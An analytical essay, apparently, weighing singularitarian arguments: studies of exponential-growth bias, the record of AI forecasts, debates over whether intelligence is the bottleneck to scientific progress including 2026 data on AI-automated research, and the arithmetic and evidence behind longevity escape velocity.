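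The 1975 experiment also had weaknesses. Wagenaar and Sagaria did not tell people what rule had produced the numbers, and many curves pass through five points. Someone who expected the growth to level off could give a sensible answer and still score as biased. Timmers and Wagenaar concluded that rising series were too difficult for everyone, so the task could not show who understood growth better. They compared the task to testing people's strength by asking them to lift 1,000 kilograms.

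*Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (Levy and Tasoff, 2012) points out that the formula predicts an error after a single period, when nothing has compounded yet. The formula also leaves out the simplest mistake, treating compound interest as simple interest.

### When people know the growth rate

Later experiments avoided the first weakness by stating the growth rate, which leaves only one correct answer. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele told 227 Swiss university students about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease and asked how many it would have in 30 days. None of the students were studying mathematics, science or engineering. Half read that cases grew by 26% a day, and the other half read that cases doubled every three days. The two rates are almost identical, and both lead to about a million cases.

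| What the students read | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |
| Grows by 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubles every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |

With *α* = 1 in the formula, the median student had a *β* of about 0.4 when the question gave the faster growth as a percentage and 0.8 when it gave a doubling time. Doubling times probably help because people can count ten doublings, but few can raise 1.26 to the thirtieth power in their heads. More than 80% of the students in each group said that most of the others would guess too low, yet most of them guessed too low themselves on the faster growth.

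The bias is also common outside universities. Levy and Tasoff asked a representative sample of Americans questions about savings and interest and paid them for accuracy. Participants answered online and could use calculators or ask friends. Levy and Tasoff's model assumes that a person compounds a fraction *a* of the interest and treats the rest as simple interest, so they expect an amount to grow by a factor of (1 + *aρ*)^*t* + (1 − *a*)*ρt* over *t* periods at interest rate *ρ*. About a third of the sample ignored compounding (*a* = 0), and 96% underestimated it. The median *a* was 0.53. Over ten periods of 30% growth, a person with the median *a* would expect a 5.8-fold increase and a person who ignored compounding would expect a fourfold one, but the correct figure is 13.8. Age and education made no difference.

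People are also too confident in their answers. *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2016) reports an experiment with 96 students in which a perfect answer earned $25 and an answer that was wrong by half or more earned nothing. Students who worked without help earned $11.33 on average, so seeing the correct answer first was worth about $13.67 to them, but students offered an average of only $5.70 for it. By this measure, 86% were overconfident, and those who understood compounding least tended to be the most overconfident.

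This helps Kurzweil in one respect, because a sceptic's confidence is a poor guide to whether their sum is correct. But the students were trying to work out where a known growth rate leads, whereas sceptics about AI usually question whether the growth rate will last.

### Viruses and graphs

During the pandemic, psychologists could study the bias in a real case of fast growth. For *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. On average, participants underestimated the growth over those days by 45.7%, guessing too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They had misperceived growth that had already happened and that the news was covering every day.

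The error was fairly easy to reduce. In one of their later studies, Lammers and colleagues told all participants that cases were doubling every three days and asked them to forecast the number 15 days ahead. Some participants first estimated the number at four earlier points, three days apart. Their final forecasts were 173% higher than those of participants who made only the 15-day forecast.

A chart's scale also affects how well people predict growth. Exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is easy to extend by eye. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. With a logarithmic scale, estimates were close to correct for the slowest epidemic, in which cases grew by an average of 31% a day.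 People underestimated most when the chart had an ordinary scale that ran up to 10,000 cases, which squashed the early growth against the bottom.

In an experiment, 521 people extended linear trends in scatterplots accurately and with little bias, but underestimated exponential ones. They sometimes seemed to mistake a noisy exponential for a quadratic curve, which bends upwards more gently. They did better if they knew more mathematics, if the scale was logarithmic, or if they saw a clean curve instead of scattered points.

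But logarithmic charts can produce errors of their own. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) showed 95 Lithuanian students charts of made-up infection figures for three countries. Of the students who saw a logarithmic scale, 96% correctly predicted which of two countries the third would follow, compared with 60% of those who saw an ordinary scale. But only 42% of the logarithmic group could read a value between two marks on the axis, compared with 86% of the ordinary group. When asked for the number of cases on a later day, students guessed too low with the ordinary scale and too high with the logarithmic one.

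Kurzweil presents his evidence on logarithmic charts, and AI researchers usually use such charts and quote doubling times. So people who follow AI closely tend to see its growth in the formats that reduce the bias, but one of these formats can lead them to expect too much.

### Did the bias spoil AI forecasts?

People have underestimated AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. The public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, while company leaders expected slightly too much.

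Kurzweil would predict this pattern if experts are more used to thinking in exponentials. But experts also know more about the next generation of models, and company leaders have often seen those models before anyone else. That knowledge could explain the ranking even if everyone handles compounding equally well.

Linear thinking does not easily explain why the superforecasters underestimated OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. They expected the companies to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. The combined figure was only about $30 billion at the end of 2025, so the superforecasters had already predicted that revenue would triple within a year.

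Todd, who was more optimistic about AI progress than most, predicted that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. A test score cannot grow exponentially for long, because it stops at 100%. Todd misjudged when models would become good enough to solve most of the problems, and could not have worked out that date from a better understanding of exponential growth.

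The strongest case for Kurzweil's explanation is the 2025 essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* by Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic. Schrittwieser compared commentators on AI to people who dismissed Covid-19 in early 2020, when the growth in cases already showed what was coming. He wrote that people notice a model making mistakes today and conclude that it will never do the job well.

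Schrittwieser's main evidence was a measure by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates how long a task can be before a model fails more than half the time. That length had been doubling about every seven months and had passed two hours. He extended the trend and predicted that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026. The forecast was good, since leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

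His success shows that extending a measured trend can beat a general impression. But the commentators he criticised had made a simpler mistake than the students in the experiments, who compounded a growth rate incorrectly. The commentators looked at what models could do at the time and paid little attention to the trend, so they had no growth rate to work from.

Asking forecasters for both a growth rate and a final value could separate these mistakes. A forecaster who gives the right rate but too low a value has failed to compound properly, while one who gives too low a rate has misjudged how fast AI is improving. Exponential growth bias probably explains some of the public's surprise, since most people have never seen AI progress expressed as a doubling time. It is a poor explanation for surprise among superforecasters and experts, who can calculate compound growth with a spreadsheet.

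### Exponentials that stopped

Even if bias had caused all these errors, that would not show that AI will keep growing exponentially. The experiments measure how people misjudge exponential growth, not whether a particular technology grows exponentially or for how long.

The bias makes intuitive doubt less informative. Suppose 90% of people would doubt a forecast of explosive growth if it were true, and 95% would doubt it if it were false. Hearing that someone doubts it should then hardly change anyone's mind, because the doubt is almost as likely in either case. But the doubt is not evidence that the forecast is right. The bias also doesn't weaken doubts based on evidence, such as the finding that each doubling of chip density now takes far more researchers than it used to.

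The chessboard story has the same limitation. The emperor got the arithmetic wrong, but nobody filled the 64th square, because the world did not have enough rice. An onlooker who saw the first twenty squares filled and expected the doubling to continue to the end of the board would also have been wrong.

Covid-19 is a more recent example. Lammers and colleagues note that the United States reached 200,000 cases in March 2020, and that cases were doubling every three days. At that rate the whole population would have caught the virus by early May. By then the country had confirmed a little over a million cases, because people had changed their behaviour and growth had slowed. Commentators who ignored exponential growth in February were badly wrong, and so was anyone who assumed at the end of March that it would continue until May.

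The clock speed of Intel's fastest processors, the number of cycles they complete each second, doubled about every two years during the 1990s and reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. Another twenty years of doubling at that rate would have brought it to almost 4,000 gigahertz, but the fastest desktop chips of 2024 ran at about 6 because faster ones grew too hot. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead, so total computing power kept rising. Kurzweil's theory predicts this kind of switch to a new method, although it did little for programs that could not divide their work among several processors.

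Even when growth stays exponential, a forecaster needs the right rate. Over twenty years, growth of about 30% a year, the recent pace for AI chips, gives a 190-fold increase, while the yearly doubling that Kurzweil reported in 2001 gives a millionfold one. People also find it hard to judge how much the rate matters. Schonger and Sele asked their students how many infections a country would avoid by cutting daily growth from 26% to 9%. The cut would avoid almost 99% of them, but most students guessed far too low.

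Schonger and Sele note that an S-curve may describe long-run growth better than an exponential. But Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) found in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that S-curves usually fit past data very well but predict the future poorly, unless the data already extend beyond the point where growth begins to slow. A sceptic who uses an S-curve to predict that AI progress will soon level off is therefore no better justified than an enthusiast who extends the exponential for another twenty years.

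## Is human intelligence what holds progress back?

A trend alone doesn't show how long it will continue, so many singularitarians also rely on a causal argument. Human brains have produced all technological progress so far. If the limits of those brains are the main thing slowing progress, building a better mind is the quickest way to solve every other problem.

Yudkowsky made the boldest version of this claim on his 1996 web page, where he wrote that problems are hard only relative to a certain level of intelligence. He argued that minds slightly smarter than people would find some "impossible" problems obvious, and that much smarter minds would find all of them obvious.

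Suppose biologists would need 50 years to solve some problem, and engineers would need 15 years to build a superhuman AI. If the AI makes research ten times as fast, building it first solves the problem in 15 + 5 = 20 years. If it makes research only 1.25 times as fast, building it first takes 15 + 40 = 55 years, five years longer than starting with the biology. The advice to build AI first therefore depends on how much the AI would speed up research.

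Taken literally, Yudkowsky's claim is false. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can work out, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. Other tasks take a minimum number of steps, even for a superintelligence. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*^2.25 operations and no fewer (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, November 2026). But singularitarians only need the weaker claim that many important problems are hard because people are not smart enough to solve them.

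### The limits of the brain

Kurzweil complains that the brain's size is fixed and its signals are slow. He estimates that it has about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performs about 200 calculations a second. Electronic circuits switch millions of times faster. The brain makes up for this slowness by doing a huge number of calculations at once, but unlike a computer, it cannot add hardware.

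Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute, gave similar figures in a passage that the futurist Michael Anissimov quotes in *Think Twice*. Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or less, and the brain cannot quickly do any calculation that takes more than about 100 steps in a row. The two also pointed out that people can copy software. A student who learns a skill improves only one mind, but an AI's owner can copy a skill the AI has learned to every machine that runs the AI.

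People could try to improve the brain instead, but Yudkowsky thought evolution had left few easy improvements. In 1996 he proposed "Algernon's Law", which holds that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage. If a simple change had helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, it would probably have spread through natural selection already. For example, a bigger brain needs more food, whereas computer designers can meet a greater need for energy by buying more electricity.

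The extropian Max More accepted that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would quickly become far more intelligent. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called this the best objection he had received. He admitted that his own law seemed to support it. All people have roughly the same level of intelligence, which might mark a point where any mind gets stuck. He replied that genes direct the wiring of human brains and people have never redesigned it, so the human level is little evidence of where a mind that could rewrite itself would stop.

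Salamon (2011) added that humans are the first species intelligent enough to build a technological civilisation, so they are unlikely to be near the highest possible intelligence. This is a good reason to think smarter minds are possible, but it does not show how much more they could achieve.

### Two years, one year, six months

The feedback argument is meant to show that improvement would be fast. Yudkowsky's 1996 version, which Papworth (2005) quotes in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, starts from the observation that computing speed doubles every two years. These are years of *work*, measured in the time the researchers experience. If the researchers are AIs running on the computers they improve, each doubling halves the time they need for the next two years' work.

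The first doubling after AI reaches human level takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2/(1 − ½) = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings would fit into those four years, so computing speed would become infinite. Yudkowsky calculated that this would happen in 2021, and added that he would like to do it sooner. According to Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010), the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had published the same argument in 1985.

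The series is implausible because, for the thirtieth doubling, the AIs would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of computers in about an eighth of a second. The predicted infinity depends on three assumptions.

1. **Each doubling takes the same amount of work.** This is false for chips, but it matters less than one might expect. At the rate at which chip research has been getting harder, each doubling needs about 15% more work than the last. The series then adds up to about 4.7 years instead of 4. The total stays finite unless each doubling takes at least twice as much work as the one before.
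2. **Nothing except thinking takes time.** Suppose each new generation of chips also takes three months to manufacture, however fast the designers think. The infinity disappears, because only a limited number of three-month periods fit into any stretch of time. Twenty doublings, a millionfold increase, would take about nine years. At the old pace they would take forty.
3. **The doublings never run out.** Physics sets a limit. Sandberg (2018) describes a quantum law under which a system with average energy *E* needs at least π*ħ*/2*E* seconds to change from one distinct state to another, where *ħ* is a constant of nature. For one joule, this allows about 6 × 10^33 changes a second. That is more than fifty doublings beyond Kurzweil's figure for the brain, so practical obstacles would probably stop the series first.

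In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) turned the second point into a theorem. He calls the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop the "generation time". Growth reaches infinity in a finite time only if the generation times have a finite sum and the improvements do not. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, this cannot happen, however large each improvement is. Growth could still be faster than exponential, and Ord considers this the default result when a feedback loop produces explosive growth. He notes that Kurzweil, despite his association with the word "singularity", thought infinite growth unlikely in a finite world.

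A finite limit on speed does little damage to the singularitarian case, since a millionfold increase in nine years would still be dramatic. A bigger problem is that the series describes speed rather than intelligence. Chalmers points out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. A mediocre researcher who thinks a million times faster may produce more ideas without producing better ones.

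Chalmers also notes that Yudkowsky later marked the 1996 page as obsolete and stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends. In a later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky considered what would happen if Intel's engineers suddenly had much faster or slower computers. He guessed that the doubling time for chips would change from eighteen months to seventeen or nineteen, because computing power was not what held the engineers back. So the loop needs machines that can take over the engineers' thinking, not just better tools for them.

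### Does more thinking keep paying off?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) replaced the series with a broader question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". If an AI uses its intelligence to improve itself, how much does each improvement help it make the next?

Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect either a small or a large return. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance, so an AI's efforts to improve itself might soon stall. But evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence did not become ten times harder. He favoured a large return but called the question an open problem.

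A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, uses computer chess as evidence for small returns. Computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially for more than thirty years, but the programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess skill, rose in a straight line.

But the Elo scale is itself logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating the same opponent by ten, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds grow exponentially. As with Kurzweil's "years of progress", the apparent rate of progress depends on the unit. Chess ratings also do not measure how much a better mind achieves in the world.

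### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, attacked the bottleneck claim in *Thinkism*, a late 2008 essay on his blog The Technium. He accepted that smarter-than-human AI was possible, perhaps well before 2045, but predicted that not much would happen the day after it arrived.

Kevin Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". Nobody can work out how cells age just by reading everything biologists have published, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Scientists have to run experiments to get them, and thinking faster does not speed up the processes in a living cell. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles. Simulations do not avoid the problem, because scientists have to test them against the real thing.

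A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how strong this objection could be. If thinking takes up a fraction *p* of the time in a project, and AI makes thinking *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. When thinking takes half the time, even infinitely fast thought only doubles the speed. When it takes 99% of the time, the limit is a hundredfold.

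Anissimov, who had worked for the Singularity Institute, answered Kelly about four years later. He argued that a smarter scientist could spend less time on experiments by running them faster, learning more from each one, running many at once and choosing the most useful ones first. His example of running many at once was a laboratory machine that does 1,536 chemical tests simultaneously. A better mind might learn from ten experiments what people would need a thousand to discover.

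He also pointed out that people often have everything they need for an invention but fail to think of it. Craftsmen had made lenses for more than two thousand years before anyone built a microscope. He said the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have made hot-air balloons, but the first famous flight came in 1783. These examples support the claim that human intelligence is the bottleneck, although historians can find other causes for the delays, such as the quality of the glass or the price of cloth.

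Another of Anissimov's examples, the technology of the Second World War, is weaker. Radar, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all appeared or matured within about six years, but people had not become more intelligent. Governments had spent more money and put more scientists to work, so the example shows that a lack of effort was holding progress back. AI could still supply that effort, as Anissimov says, because its owners could run thousands of copies.

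Kelly is right that thought cannot replace data, but cleverer scientists do need less of it, as Anissimov argues. In the formula, Kelly treats the time for experiments as fixed, while Anissimov expects AI to shorten it. How much it can be shortened depends on the field. A chemist can run a thousand reactions at once, but a biologist testing whether a drug protects people for twenty years cannot finish in one year by enrolling twenty times as many people.

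### The compressed 21st century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a position between the two in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei borrowed the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, more pilots hardly help. For intelligence, Amodei suggested asking how much an extra unit would help with a given task, and what else the task needs.

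Amodei lists five other things that can limit progress:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells, animals and machines take time to respond
- missing data, as in particle physics, where even brilliant theorists have to wait for new measurements
- complexity, because some systems are so chaotic that a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead
- people, including their laws, their habits and their reluctance to adopt new technology
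- the laws of physics

Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first. Over time, an intelligent AI could find ways around some of them, though not around the laws of physics. For instance, it could invent an experiment that works in a dish instead of an animal.

Amodei forecasts that powerful AI could bring about the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, which Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century". Much of the argument for this tenfold speed-up rests on the history of discovery. Amodei thinks that a small number of breakthroughs drive most progress in biology, and that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests that talent is scarce. For example, scientists knew of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, for about 25 years before anyone realised that it could edit genes.

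Amdahl's law implies that research can become ten times as fast, as Amodei forecasts, only if everything other than thinking fits into a tenth of the time the whole process takes today. AI would have to make experiments, manufacturing and clinical trials much faster too, or do without many of them. Amodei's forecast therefore depends on Anissimov's reply to Kelly being largely right, but it is far more cautious than Yudkowsky's four-year series.

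### When software improves software

Improving AI software avoids some of Kelly's objections, since the experiments run on computers and don't depend on slow biological processes such as cell division. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, examines what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI researchers while the number of chips stayed the same. Forethought expects that companies could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress would speed up at once, but it is less obvious whether it would keep accelerating.

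Two forces compete. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but the easiest improvements come first, so later ones take more work. Ord explains a standard way for economists to describe this:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1 − *β*)

This is a version of the earlier equation for chip research. Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* is the number of researchers, *δ* is a constant and 1 − *β* replaces φ. A larger *β* means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. The new term, *λ*, is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles their output. If the researchers are AIs running on a fixed number of chips, *L* rises in proportion to *A*, and the right-hand side becomes proportional to *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*). Progress then keeps accelerating if *λ* is greater than *β*.

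Suppose *λ* is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes six months. Later progress then depends on how much efficiency rises when total research effort doubles.

| Gain in efficiency from doubling total research effort | Length of the first four doublings, in months |
|---|---|
| 4 times | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 |
| 2 times | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 1.4 times | 6, 12, 24, 48 |

Past data can show which row is closest to the truth. Forethought's condition for a software intelligence explosion is that software has been improving faster than the research effort behind it has been growing. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of large language models doubles about every six months, or quadruples each year. The number of researchers has probably grown more slowly, so Forethought concludes that the condition is likely to hold.

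The estimate depends heavily on what counts as research effort. Forethought counts people, but those people also had increasing computing power for their experiments. The computing power used to train the best models has grown four- to fivefold a year, at least as fast as software efficiency. If much of the progress came from the extra experiments, automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would achieve less than the past trend suggests.

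Forethought recognises this obstacle and adds that training each new model can take months. It replies that with more efficient algorithms, experiments and training runs also need less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. This could greatly shorten Ord's generation time, but not to zero.

AI researchers were divided on the question before the latest advances. In the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), they considered the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years. The median answer was a 41–60% chance that the argument was broadly correct. The median was much the same in surveys going back to 2016, despite years of rapid progress in AI.

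### Mathematics and AI research in 2026

The bottleneck claim is most plausible in mathematics, where thought is nearly the only input. Mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow, and computers can check many proofs automatically. AI has now solved or helped solve some of the field's most famous problems. In November 2026, people used AI to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem about the shapes such spaces can take, as GeekRadar (December 2026) reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

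Generations of excellent mathematicians had worked on these problems. They didn't lack data or equipment, so their thinking must have held them back. This is strong evidence that human intelligence is the bottleneck in mathematics, whether the AI had better ideas or simply tried many more. It is weaker evidence about medicine or energy, where a correct idea is only the start of the work.

AI research lies somewhere in between, because it needs both ideas and expensive computing. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed tasks from researchers without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Results varied widely with the kind of work. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents succeeded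 in 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed in 75% of those that involved complex code for running models.

People still do much of the hardest work. When OpenAI published earlier figures in September, Fortune (2026) reported that people still set its research priorities and decided which results to pursue. Agents had needed human help on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that computing power had also grown substantially, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the agents.

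Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its overall rate of progress, Decrypt (October 2026) reports in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability kept rising at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

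OpenAI's task figures are consistent with DeepMind's index because OpenAI measured how much of the work agents can do, while DeepMind measured how fast its models were improving. Even if agents could do 46% of *all* research work instantly, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to about 1.9 times. The real effect should be smaller, because OpenAI's figure covers only tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to hand over.

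AI may also have helped keep DeepMind's trend steady. If each advance takes more work than the last, progress would have slowed without extra effort, and agents may have supplied some of that effort. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, has since given AI more credit, calling its help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The News International covered the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

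A better test would measure how quickly models improve when researchers' supply of chips is held fixed, to separate the agents' contribution from the growth in computing power. If that rate kept rising as agents took over more of the work, that would be direct evidence of the feedback loop singularitarians expect. Neither company's figures show this yet.

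## Could AI put an end to ageing and death?

Ageing is the problem many singularitarians most want a greater intelligence to solve. Diseases that become more common with age cause about 70% of deaths worldwide, according to *Progress at LEVF* (2025), a newsletter from the LEV Foundation, a charity that funds research on reversing ageing. If AI could cure ageing soon, it might prevent most such deaths among people alive today.

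Kurzweil's own goal is never to die, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?* (2025). His public claim is slightly weaker. When the presenter of Science Friday recalled his idea that people might live forever, Kurzweil replied, "That's not exactly what I'm saying." He predicts that medicine will soon add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes.

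### Four bridges

Kurzweil and the doctor Terry Grossman describe a series of "bridges" rather than a single cure. Each bridge only has to keep a person alive until the next one is ready.

1. **Present medicine.** Kurzweil takes numerous pills and puts great effort into prevention. The essay *Lifetime and world-time in accelerated medicine* describes this as a way to improve his chances of living to see the next stage.
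2. **Biotechnology.** In the 2020s, AI helps scientists find new drugs and treatments. Kurzweil thinks these will not cure ageing but will keep many people alive into the 2030s.
3. **Nanotechnology.** In the 2030s, tiny robots in the bloodstream destroy germs and adjust the levels of hormones, nutrients and toxins, taking over the work of failing organs. He expects them to largely overcome disease and ageing by the end of that decade.
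4. **Backup.** In the mid-2040s, people copy the contents of their minds to computers, so that the death of the body no longer destroys the information. Whether the restored copy would be the same person is a separate question.

The goal of the first two bridges is "longevity escape velocity", the condition in which medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year. *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here's how* (Kurzweil, 2024), an extract from his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, expected "the most diligent and informed people" to reach it by around 2030. By June 2026 Kurzweil was giving the date as 2032, still about six years away, according to Business Today (2026).

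### The arithmetic of escape velocity

Each year a person lives uses up a year of their remaining life expectancy, but better medicine can add some time back. If a person starts with *R* years left and medicine adds *g* years per calendar year, they have *R* − (1 − *g*)*t* years left after *t* years. Someone with 20 years left lives another 25 years if *g* stays at 0.2, and another 40 if it stays at 0.5. If *g* stays at 1, they always have 20 years left.

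Kurzweil expects the gain to grow. Suppose it is 0.2 for ten years, 0.5 for the next ten and 1 after that. The table compares two people, one starting with 20 years left and the other with 10.

| Time from now | Gain per year over the previous decade | Younger person has left | Older person has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 20 years | 10 years |
| 10 years | 0.2 | 12 years | 2 years |
| 20 years | 0.5 | 7 years | none (ran out in year 14) |
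| 30 years | 1 | 7 years | none |

A person's remaining life expectancy stops shrinking only when medical progress adds a full year to it each year. For the younger person, this happens in year 20, with seven years left. The older person has died by then, even though medicine improved at the same rate for both.

The biologist Aubrey de Grey, who introduced the idea, expected this dividing line to be sharp. In *Escape Velocity* (2004), he estimated that the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. People slightly too old for the first therapies would spend many frail years at high risk of death, while slightly younger people would never become that frail.

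People who reach escape velocity could still die soon, because remaining life expectancy is an average. If it stays at seven years and the risk of death is the same every year, about 13% of the survivors die each year, and half the original group is dead within five years. They would need to gain much more than one year of life expectancy per year to return to good health. Even a complete cure for ageing would not prevent all deaths from accidents, violence and infections. A person who kept the death risk of a healthy young adult, roughly one in a thousand per year, would have an even chance of living another 700 years.

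De Grey also expressed the condition in terms of death rates. At the ages when most people die, the risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age. If death rates at every age fell by about 10% a year, an 81-year-old next year would face about the same risk as an 80-year-old faces now.

Recent progress has been much slower. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) examined 450 regions of Western Europe. During the 2010s, the probability of dying between the ages of 75 and 84 fell by 1.4% a year, about a seventh of de Grey's rate. At that pace, a person's risk of death doubles about every eight and a half years as they age, instead of every seven.

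### Repairing the body

De Grey wants doctors to repair the damage of ageing rather than slow ageing down. His programme, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), treats ageing as damage that the body's normal chemistry leaves behind. It sorts the damage into seven categories, such as the loss of cells and the build-up of worn-out cells that no longer divide. Each category needs its own therapy, which patients would receive repeatedly.

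He argued that the first therapies would not have to be very good. If they lengthened healthy life by 30%, people would gain about 20 years, during which scientists could develop better ones. Doctors also would not need to understand everything that causes the damage, only how to remove it.

Many biologists think he underestimates the problem. García-Barranquero and Pérez-González (2025), in *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging*, cite the objection that nobody has shown the programme works in complex organisms. They add that its supporters often blame weak evidence on a lack of money rather than consider that the theory might be wrong.

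De Grey proposed a clear test, which was to treble the remaining lifespan of mice that had already lived two-thirds of a normal life. In 2004 he thought scientists would probably manage this within ten years if they had perhaps $100 million a year. He expected this to convince the public that ageing was curable. He thought effective human therapies would take at least 25 years, and possibly 100.

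The LEV Foundation, where de Grey leads the research, now aims to add 12 months to the lives of mice that normally live about 30 months, with treatment starting at 18 months of age. His original target would have added about 20 months.

For its first large study, the LEV Foundation gave 1,000 middle-aged mice different combinations of four treatments: the drug rapamycin, a drug meant to kill worn-out cells, a gene therapy and stem cells from young donors. The last mouse died in February 2025. *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* reports that mice given all four treatments lived longer on average than untreated mice, but the oldest survivors did not live radically longer.

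In males, the full combination did better than rapamycin alone for most of the study. In females, rapamycin alone did nearly as well as all four treatments, and mice that received everything except rapamycin lost their early advantage. These results are awkward for de Grey's theory because rapamycin alters metabolism, an approach his foundation considers unpromising. The foundation attributes the results to damage returning after a single round of repair. It plans to repeat the treatments in a study of 2,000 mice, with the main results due in 2028.

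The foundation is still trying to raise about $5 million for that study, far less than the sum in de Grey's forecast. He can fairly say that nobody funded the programme he described, but 22 years later he has not reached his goal in mice.

### Have gains in life expectancy run out?

During the twentieth century, life expectancy in rich countries rose by about three years per decade. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Aging*, the public health researcher S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues examined whether this had continued, using death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Italy, Switzerland, Sweden, Spain, Hong Kong and the United States. Gains had slowed almost everywhere except in South Korea and Hong Kong, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*.

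Olshansky's team also estimated how many children born in 2019 would live to 100. Even in Hong Kong, which has the longest-lived population, the estimate was only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys. The averages across all ten populations were 5.1% and 1.8%. The team concluded that radical life extension is implausible this century unless scientists find a way to slow ageing.

Bonnet and colleagues offer a partial reply. They found that slow progress in the regions with the lowest life expectancy had pulled down the averages, while gains in the leading regions slowed much less. Among the top tenth of regions, men's life expectancy at birth rose by 90 days a year in the 1990s and 77 days a year in the 2010s. They concluded that people have not yet reached a limit.

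Their evidence is weaker for women, whose gains in the leading regions fell from 60 days a year to 44. The top tenth also changed over time, as the regions that led in the 1990s slowed down and others replaced them. In any case, a gain of 77 days a year is far below escape velocity.

*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) uses six methods to forecast how long people born between 1939 and 2000 will live in 23 rich countries. In the countries with the highest life expectancy, it rose by 0.46 years with each successive birth year from 1900 to 1938. For people born from 1939 to 2000, the forecast gain is only 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year.

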